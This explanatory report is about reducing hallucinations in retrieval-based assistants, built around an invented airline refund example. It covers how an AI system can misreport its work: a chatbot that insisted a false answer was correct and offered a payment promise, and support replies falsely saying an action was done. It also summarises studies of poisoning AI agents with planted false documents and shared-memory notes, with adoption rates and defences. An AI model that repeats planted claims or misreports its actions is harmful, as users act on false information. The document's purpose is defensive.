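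The appearance of the documents mattered more than adding extra ones. With three planted documents, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the documents looked like research papers, 53% for blogs, 44% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the documents to a less authoritative institution also reduced the rate, from 61% to 46%. This suggests that a retracted paper could be a particularly risky source, because it still looks like research and carries the name of a journal. Developers who use scientific papers should check them against retraction records before adding them and regularly afterwards.

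Timing had a larger effect. The agent adopted the conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the false documents arrived just before it wrote the report, compared with 40.5% when the documents were there from the start. Earlier exposure probably leaves more time for other evidence to displace the claim.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models received ten search results at a time. They accepted an invented claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated, and at least 98% when five or more were. Genuine pages seldom mention an event that never happened, which may be why one fabricated page was usually enough. In a version of the experiment where the claims appeared only in search results, models accepted about 77% of the least plausible claims and 96–97% of the others.

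A true statement in the source documents offers some protection against a false one. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that relied on notes shared between AI agents. When no true note competed with a false one, the models repeated the false note as fact 97–99% of the time. When a true note was also present, they gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and both values in another 29%. The rate of giving only the false value rose to 42% when there were three or more false notes beside the true one.

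For the airline, this means the current refund page has to appear in the search results whenever an old one does. It also means five forgotten copies of the old page could do more harm than one.

### Tests on false claims in circulation

Planted documents let researchers control what a model reads, but they may be more or less convincing than real falsehoods. In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published results from a test using claims circulating online. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact didn't publish the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

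Many of the errors involved pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated photo of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. In those cases, the model may have misread the image instead of copying a false source. A clearer source error came from a question about whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing fake news articles. If those articles supported the claim, a groundedness check would have passed it.

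Publishing a correction often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact's article appeared. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok corrected a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated a false statement that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the normal ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published corrections were probably available to the model.

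Web access can make a chatbot more useful but also expose it to more false pages. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chatbots repeated false claims twice as often as they had a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). During that year, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

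A July 2026 test gave somewhat better results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were worded as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed more than half the time. The two NewsGuard tests used different claims, so the difference in their results isn't a reliable measure of progress.

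The available sources seem to affect accuracy in these live tests too. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. NPR also reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found more inaccurate answers on subjects where questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce.

### Owners, expiry dates and old versions

The airline controls its own collection, so it can remove many errors before the assistant reads them. Each page needs a named owner who knows when the rule changes, and a record that software can use. Here is an invented record for the refund page:

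| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Fares manager |
| Applies to | Standard tickets booked on or after 1 March 2026 |
| Rule | Refund requests within 30 days of booking |
| Origin | Fare decision of 10 February 2026 |
| Last confirmed | 1 September 2026 |
| Expires | 1 March 2027 |
| Replaces | The 60-day page, for earlier bookings |

The search software can exclude pages that have expired. If no valid page is left, the assistant should abstain and the software should alert the page's owner. The assistant will sometimes withhold a correct answer because nobody renewed a page, so the software should also alert the owner a few weeks before the expiry date.

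An expiry date doesn't help if the rule changes the day after somebody confirms the page. The process for changing a fare should therefore require the owner to update the page before the new rule takes effect. Owners may also renew pages without reading them. The airline can make this less likely by asking them to enter the current refund period from the fare decision instead of just clicking "confirm".

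The airline sometimes needs to keep the old version. A customer who booked in February may still be entitled to 60 days, and an answer based on the new page would be wrong for that customer. The airline can move the old page to an archive that the software searches only when a booking was made under the old rule. It should delete pages that no longer apply to anyone, along with any copies in PDFs, translations and the assistant's search index.

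If there are thousands of pages to check, staff should start with the ones the assistant uses most often to answer questions where a mistake would have serious consequences. An error in a rarely read page about lounge furniture can wait.

### Finding pages that disagree

Software can look for conflicts across the whole collection before any customer asks a question. For refund rules, it could extract the fare, booking dates and refund period from every page, then list each fare with more than one refund period for the same dates. If the old page has no dates, the software would list its 60-day period beside the current page's 30-day period, and the owner could decide which is right.

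Software that looks for conflicts between pages produces false alarms when a page leaves out a condition, such as the type of ticket. It also misses an error that no other page contradicts, either because every page gives the same wrong figure, such as 60 days, or because only one page covers the subject.

A conflict between a document and the model's own knowledge can be another warning. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train a model to estimate how strongly its memory and the retrieved documents each support an answer. A conflict score measures how far the two disagree. The training examples cover four cases:

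| | Documents contain the answer | Documents don't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has learned the answer** | Answer | Answer from memory |
| **Model hasn't learned the answer** | Answer from the documents | Abstain |

The researchers report a better balance between answering and abstaining than earlier methods. But they used an answer key to sort the training examples, and the airline has no such key when a customer asks a question. The disagreement looks the same whether the model learned 60 days and the page gives 30, or the reverse. The airline can use the score to decide when someone should check a page, but not to determine which figure is right.

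### Checking documents before they enter the collection

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences against false documents. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. The second was another agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and corrected the text. These are the results for one research system, DeerFlow, with three different models:

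| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt asking for corroboration | 37–57% |
| Recheck of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but for one model the combination was slightly worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

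Yet the same models could recognise the false documents when that was their only task. The researchers had kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. Three of those models then powered the research agents, which often adopted the documents' conclusions. Checking each document when it arrives therefore seems better than relying on an agent to notice the problem while writing a report.

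For public facts, a developer could use a model with web search for this first check and have a person review anything the model rejects. Web search is much less useful for the airline's own refund rule, since the web may contain only more copies of the old page. Staff would need to check the page against the fare decision.

### Agreement between copied sources

Asking for several sources helps only if they obtained the fact separately. Suppose three pages give a limit of 60 days and one gives 30. Assume that one of these figures is right, that both are equally likely before anyone looks at the pages, and that each page is right 80% of the time. If the pages are independent, the odds in favour of 60 days are:

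(0.8 ÷ 0.2)<sup>3 − 1</sup> = 16 to 1

If two of the three pages are copies of the third, they add no information. The airline then has one original page for each figure, so the two figures are equally likely to be correct, but a majority vote would still choose 60 days.

NPR describes how a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread a fake video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point*. The video claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Checking the magazine would have exposed the fake, even though the number of websites repeating the claim made it look better supported.

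Software can find some copies by looking for long shared passages, the same unusual mistake or links to the same original. It will miss many reworded copies, and AI makes rewording easy. Tracing where each source got its information is more reliable. At the airline, the help page, the chatbot script and the airport leaflet probably all come from one fare decision, so their agreement shows only that staff copied it consistently.

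Records of what the airline does are more independent. If the refund system has rejected every request made after day 30, that is good evidence against the 60-day page. It isn't proof, because the system may be applying the wrong rule, but someone should investigate the difference.

### Scoring the reliability of sources

Some systems give more weight to sources that seem reliable. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model scores each statement's credibility. The software combines that score with the statement's relevance to the question and builds its answer from the highest-scoring statements. Jiang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three sets of questions to which they had added misinformation.

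Using a model to score statements in the source documents can work if the model has learned enough about the subject to recognise a false one. But it has no good basis for choosing between a 30-day and a 60-day refund limit on a standard ticket, because both are plausible and its training data probably includes airlines with each rule.

*Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) uses "trust" to mean how well the retrieved documents match the search. Its method pulls the model's wording towards those documents, more strongly when the match is good. The paper states that this trust signal "does not aim to verify factual correctness". An outdated refund page matches a question about refunds as well as a current page does, so the method could make the assistant more likely to answer "60 days".

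Rating sources by how often they agree with each other can fail when most pages copy an outdated rule, because the copies will get high ratings and the one updated page will get a low one. Using reputable sources isn't always enough either. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a study in which chatbots struggled to judge claims, even though nearly 99% of the sources they cited had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard. Giving the chatbots evidence selected in advance helped. The claims all came from one fact-checking organisation, PolitiFact, and most were old, so the benefit may be smaller for breaking news.

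Sources have to be scored for reliability against a record that isn't one of them. The airline could take 50 statements about fares from its help pages and 50 from its airport leaflets, and have staff check them against the signed fare decisions. If 48 of the help-page statements are correct, the pages' estimated accuracy on fares is 96%, though with a sample this small the true figure could easily be anywhere from 86% to 99%. The airline should score each subject separately, because a leaflet with reliable directions to a lounge may have old refund rules.

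A good score describes the source as a whole, so individual pages can still be wrong. The 60-day page could be one of the few errors in a collection that is 96% correct, so the airline should still check answers about refund periods against the fare table.

### Showing dates and disagreement to the user

An answer can include the evidence a user needs to judge it: "Standard tickets booked since 1 March 2026 have a 30-day refund limit (fares page, confirmed 1 September 2026)." A customer who booked in February can then see that the rule may not apply. The date given for the source should be when its owner last confirmed the rule. The date of the last edit is less useful because the edit may have changed only the page's layout.

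If sources disagree, a research tool should report the disagreement at the start of its answer and cite the source of each claim. In NPR's test, Meta AI noted that it couldn't find official confirmation of the story about Ukrainian soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph, when a reader could already have accepted the claim.

The airline's customers, by contrast, can't tell which of two refund pages is current, so a reply that lists both leaves them to guess. The assistant should withhold the figure and pass the question to someone who can look up the fare decision. The page's owner should then correct it so that the next customer gets an answer.

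## Testing a deployed application and correcting it after release

An airline that tunes each check separately can still release an assistant that gives too many wrong answers, because customers ask questions nobody expected. To find out what answers customers will receive, the airline has to test the whole application with the search, prompt and guardrails all switched on.

### Choosing the test questions

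The best test questions come from real use. Before launch, the airline can take them from emails and chats with its human staff. After launch, it can take a random sample from the assistant's logs. Staff should remove personal details but keep the spelling mistakes, missing information and follow-up questions, because tidied questions are easier to answer.

A random sample will contain few of the cases where assistants tend to fail, so the airline needs some extra sets:

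| Set | Number | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real questions | 300 | The right answer |
| Subjects where errors are costly, such as refunds | 100 | The right answer, or an abstention if the pages don't settle it |
| Questions that no page answers | 50 | An abstention |
| Questions whose source document is known to be wrong | 50 | An abstention, or the right answer from another source |

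The airline can use only the random sample to estimate how often customers get wrong answers. If it pooled all 500 results, the error rate would depend mostly on how many hard questions its staff had added.

Unanswerable questions are most useful when they resemble ones the assistant can answer. Almost any model will decline to give a pilot's birthday, but it may invent an answer about a pet's ticket because the question resembles dozens of ordinary refund questions. Some questions should also contain a false assumption, such as "Why did you extend the refund limit to 90 days?"

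For the last set, staff can make a test copy of the document collection and change "30 days" to "60 days" on the refund page. They should run the questions twice, once with the correct figure on another page and once without it. The test shows whether any of the airline's defences stops the planted figure.

Specialists should write some of the test questions on high-risk subjects, because they know which wrong answers do harm. Foley's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* describes a New York City chatbot whose advice would have led citizens to break city and federal laws. A lawyer who knew those laws could have written questions to expose this before launch.

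The airline should keep these questions separate from the ones it used to set thresholds or improve the prompt. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt, documents and guardrails, because the results apply only to that combination.

### Grading truth and groundedness separately

Each answer needs grades from two people who know the subject. The first judges whether the answer is true by comparing it with the signed fare decision, without seeing the pages the assistant retrieved. The second judges whether it is grounded in those pages, using nothing else. If one person gave both grades with the retrieved pages open, an outdated page could mislead them just as it misled the assistant.

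The software should save each answer as it was before the guardrails acted, so that graders can also judge the blocked ones. Suppose these are the results for the 300 random questions:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct answer released | 250 |
| Wrong answer released | 8 |
| Assistant abstained | 12 |
| Guardrail blocked a correct answer | 14 |
| Guardrail blocked a wrong answer | 16 |

Of the 258 released answers, 3.1% were wrong, and 14% of customers got no answer. The guardrails blocked 16 of 24 wrong answers (a recall of 67%) and 14 of 264 correct ones (a false positive rate of 5.3%). Graders should also check how many of the 12 abstentions were needless because a page contained the answer.

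The two grades for the released answers might look like this:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | 243 | 5 |
| **Not grounded** | 7 | 3 |

About 96% of the answers were grounded and 97% were correct, but the ungrounded answers and the wrong answers were mostly different ones. A better groundedness check could catch the three wrong answers that lacked support, but not the other five, which came from an outdated page or from a page about the wrong fare. The seven correct answers without support also need attention, because the model may keep giving them after the rules change.

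### No errors in 300 answers

Suppose a vendor tests 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be:

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

That is about 1 in 20, so a perfect result is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At 10,000 answers a month, 1% is 100 wrong answers. A handy approximation is that after *n* correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence:

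| Independent answers, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The answers have to be independent. If the vendor asked 30 questions ten times each, a buyer may learn little more from the 300 results than from 30, because the assistant tends to repeat its successes and failures. Small groups of questions within a test also provide limited evidence. If only 20 of the 300 questions concerned pets, a perfect score on those 20 is compatible with an error rate of 14% on questions about pets.

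Even when a test finds errors, the true error rate remains uncertain. The airline's 8 wrong answers out of 258 are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. To show reliably that a new version had reduced errors from 3% to 2%, the airline would need nearly 4,000 answers from each version if it used different questions for each. Running the same questions through both versions usually takes fewer, because staff can concentrate on the questions that only one version got wrong.

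### Legal research tools

The figure of up to 33% for legal research tools, mentioned earlier, comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues that first appeared in 2024. They wrote 202 questions before running the test, including some with false assumptions and some about recent changes in the law, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

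In a test of 202 questions, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. With that many questions, a measured rate of 17% could reflect a true rate of roughly 12–23%. Lexis+ AI was much more useful than Ask Practical Law AI despite having the same hallucination rate. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately and gave an incomplete answer or none to most of the rest.

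These products had strong data controls. They searched professionally edited legal databases and linked their answers to sources, but some errors still got through. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, even though in 2022 the Supreme Court had overruled the case that it came from. A groundedness check could have passed this answer because the old decision is a real document that supports it. Westlaw's tool made up a provision of the bankruptcy rules, which a search of the rules would have exposed. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage.

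Later tests measured different things, so they don't show how much the hallucination rates have fallen. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked without them, or with no AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and work done with o1-preview contained more. The students could correct a tool's mistakes before handing in their work, as a careful lawyer would, so the results are a weaker measure of how often the tools' unedited answers contain hallucinations.

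In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for 200 research questions. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose products Magesh and colleagues had tested, did not take part. The scores combined accuracy with the quality of the citations and whether the answer suited a client, so a score of 78% doesn't mean 22% of answers were false.

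### DoorDash's support assistant

The delivery company DoorDash described its assistant for couriers in a 2024 engineering post, *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*. The assistant summarises the courier's problem, searches help articles and past cases, and writes a reply from what it finds.

DoorDash first tried checking every reply with a language model, but found this too slow and expensive. It then added a cheaper first check, which compares the wording of the reply with the retrieved articles. Replies that look doubtful go to a language model, which tests whether they are grounded, fit the conversation and follow company policy. If the software can't produce an acceptable reply, a human agent can take over. A separate AI judge grades conversations afterwards, and people review a sample to check its grades.

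According to DoorDash, the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and serious compliance problems by 99%. The post gives no starting rate, so readers can't tell how many errors remain. A 90% cut would leave 1% of replies wrong if the rate had been 10%, and 0.2% if it had been 2%. Outdated help articles could still cause errors, and DoorDash lists improving them among its remaining work.

The post also describes errors that a refund example wouldn't reveal, such as replying in the wrong language or telling a courier that the system has done something when it hasn't. To catch such a false claim, the software has to compare the reply with its record of completed actions.

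### Clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Several of them worked for Tortus, which sells a note-taking tool to doctors. The team used a language model to write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, trying 18 combinations of prompts and workflows. Doctors then checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes against the transcripts.

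| | Share of sentences | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in the notes | 191 of 12,999 (1.5%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions from the transcripts | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.5%) | 286 (17%) |

An error was major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The hallucination rate was 1.5% per sentence, and notes averaged 29 sentences. If each of the 84 major hallucinations was in a different note, 19% of the notes would contain one. A groundedness check tests only what a note contains, so it can't find omissions, which were much more common.

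The main controls were the transcript, which was the only source for each note, and the prompt's instructions. Some notes still contained statements that had no basis in the transcript or reversed its meaning, for example by denying a symptom the patient had reported. The researchers reported that changing the prompts and workflow reduced major errors to below the rates earlier studies had found in notes written by people.

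The doctors compared notes with transcripts, so they measured groundedness. If speech recognition turned "15 milligrams" into "50 milligrams", a note that copied the mistake would pass. A clinic testing such a tool should have someone compare a sample of notes with the recordings. It should also measure how many errors doctors leave in when they sign the notes, which an offline test can't show.

Tests like this are still scarce. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed research up to July 2026 and included 21 sources, only five of which reported experiments or tests of models. One of the five, a 2025 study of a retrieval system for urology, included a question about a made-up disease called "Aadhises", which the system correctly declined to answer. The question is a good example of an unanswerable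 one, though the study had only 150 questions.

### User reports and sampled audits

After release, the airline can put a "report a mistake" button beside each answer. Reports are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but they give a poor estimate of the error rate because customers mainly report mistakes that they notice. A customer who loses a refund after being told "60 days" is likely to complain, as Moffatt did, but one who is told "14 days" instead of 30 may never apply, and so never discover the mistake.

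The airline therefore also needs staff to grade a random sample of answers each month. It can check more of the answers about refunds, as long as it allows for this when it works out the total. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 answers concern refunds, and staff grade 150 of those and 150 of the rest. They find six errors about refunds (4%) and one elsewhere (0.67%). The estimated rate for all answers is:

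0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.67% = 1.0%

Simply dividing seven errors by 300 answers would give 2.3%. The audit should also sample abstentions and blocked answers, since customers who never saw a correct answer rarely report that it was missing.

### Tracing an error

To find the cause of a wrong answer, staff need a log of the question, the pages the search returned and their versions, the prompt, the model version, the answer before and after the guardrails, and each check's score. They can then go through the application in order:

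| Stage | Test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Compare the retrieved page with the fare decision | Correct or archive the page |
| Retrieval | See whether the search returned the page for this fare and date | Fix the page's labels or the search |
| Generation | Give the model the correct page and ask again | Change the prompt or the model |
| Guardrail | Look up what each check decided and why | Add a rule, or adjust the check |

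More than one stage can fail. For example, an outdated page may supply "60 days" and no guardrail checks it against the fare table. If the search returned nothing useful and the model answered from memory, the original fault may lie in training data that the airline can't inspect. The airline can still add a page on the subject or make the assistant decline to answer when no page is relevant.

Repeating a question once isn't enough to test generation, because a model's answers vary. If the model gets the question wrong one time in ten, a single repeat has a 90% chance of missing the mistake, ten repeats have a 35% chance, and 30 have a 4% chance.

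Once staff have corrected the source, they should search the log for every other answer that used it and contact the customers who received those answers. A customer who read "60 days" last week can still meet the real deadline if the airline writes in time. Staff should then ask the original question again, along with several rewordings, to check that the error is gone. An old copy of the page may still be in the airline's search index, and Full Fact found that some models kept repeating a false claim after Full Fact had published a correction.

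### Retesting after a change

The developer should turn every confirmed error into a permanent test question with its correct answer. Rerunning these questions shows whether old mistakes have returned, but the results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because the developer has already fixed those mistakes.

The airline should run the full test again whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a guardrail, because small edits can have large effects, as Commey found with generic prompt rules. After a change to one document, the airline can rerun only the questions that retrieve it, but it also has to update the fare table and the answer key. Otherwise the guardrail will block the new answer, or the test will mark it wrong.

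A model provider may also update a model without changing its name. The airline can ask for a version that won't change, if the provider offers one, and run a small set of test questions every day to catch sudden changes. If the results get worse, it can go back to the previous version while staff look for the cause.

### German rulings on a clinic and a search engine

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, 2026). German courts have since reached similar results and said more about precautions.

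In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, whether its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, then gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and frequently asked questions, and both sides agreed that these contained no false statement about the two doctors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised the genuine specialist titles of other doctors at the company, so the chatbot may have attached those titles to the wrong people.

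After a consumer association complained about the chatbot's claims, the company switched the chatbot off. The company added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter to remove that word from replies. But it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making them, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 in costs for the warning letter. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company controlled, according to the judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

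The court used the quick repair as evidence against the company. In its view, patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the company could have blocked the false titles before launch, since it did so easily afterwards. The court also rejected the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes. It reasoned that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. It left open whether a leading question from the user would change the result.

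A filter that removes the word for a specialist can also block true statements about doctors who hold the title. Checking each doctor's name against a list of verified qualifications would have stopped the false claims while blocking fewer true ones.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may indicate a trend towards holding companies strictly liable (without proof of fault) for what chatbots on their own websites say. It also notes that neither case involved a major incident and that the German one is still on appeal.

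Later in May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I) ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google's search box had suggested searching for a publishing company's name with the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "yes" and accused the company of subscription traps and frequent name changes. The AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies. LG München I (2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, and the first source listed didn't mention the publishers at all.

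Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the summary made sense on its own and gave no sign of being unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court also said Google could have compared the summary with its source pages. A groundedness check might well have caught these claims.

Google's handling of the complaint didn't help its case either. When the publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, it directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court found that even after the complaint, Google hadn't compared the summary with its sources.

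The ruling treats the summary as Google's own statement, which *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) identifies as the unusual part of the case. Google has said it will appeal, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle.

### Chinese rulings on care and harm

A Chinese court accepted an operator's precautions as sufficient in a case with very different facts. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When Liang objected, it replied that the information was correct and produced a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after Liang supplied the university's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

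The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. An AI system can't make a legally binding promise, and nothing showed that the company had meant to make one through the chatbot. The chatbot was a service, not a product, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault.

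The court found that the company was not at fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat, had completed the required security filings, and had shown evidence of several layers of guardrails. The judges did not expect it to verify every answer on every subject, which they considered beyond current technology. Liang had also suffered no actual harm. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that under this approach users have to prove both fault and harm.

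This should give the airline little reassurance, because its assistant answers questions about the airline's own rules on a limited number of subjects, and current technology can easily check a refund period against a table. The Hangzhou court also said it would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. The judgment itself has not been published, so other developers can't tell which guardrails the court found sufficient.

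Chinese AI providers can be liable when a false answer damages someone's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports one such ruling, which did not impose strict liability. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), a short machine-written entry in an incident database, describes what may be the same dispute. In that case, a court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI falsely said that a lawyer had gone to prison. The entry contrasts this with a search platform that escaped liability for links to pirated television, partly because it had acted promptly.

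The German and Chinese results differ partly because the claimants asked for different things. The German claimants mainly asked for an order to stop false statements, and the Munich court noted that such an order doesn't require fault. Liang asked for money, so the company's precautions and the lack of harm could decide the case.

### Defamation cases in the United States

Warnings helped OpenAI in an American defamation case. When the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it falsely claimed that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Cai, *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the court refused to dismiss the case early (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*).

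In May 2025 the same court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limits to Riehl, who soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court also considered OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its warnings to users, and found that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. OpenAI would have had a much harder case if a reader had believed the answer and acted on it.

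A newer case may test what a company has to do once it knows about an error. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI tools, and in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One issue is "actual malice", which in American libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving it, which involves incriminating statements a chatbot allegedly made about its own maker. A chatbot can generate false statements about its maker as easily as about anyone else, so records of complaints and the company's responses would be much better evidence.

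California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. The company can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. For an airline, that evidence would include dated test results, the log of the customer's conversation and a record of when staff learned of the error and corrected it.
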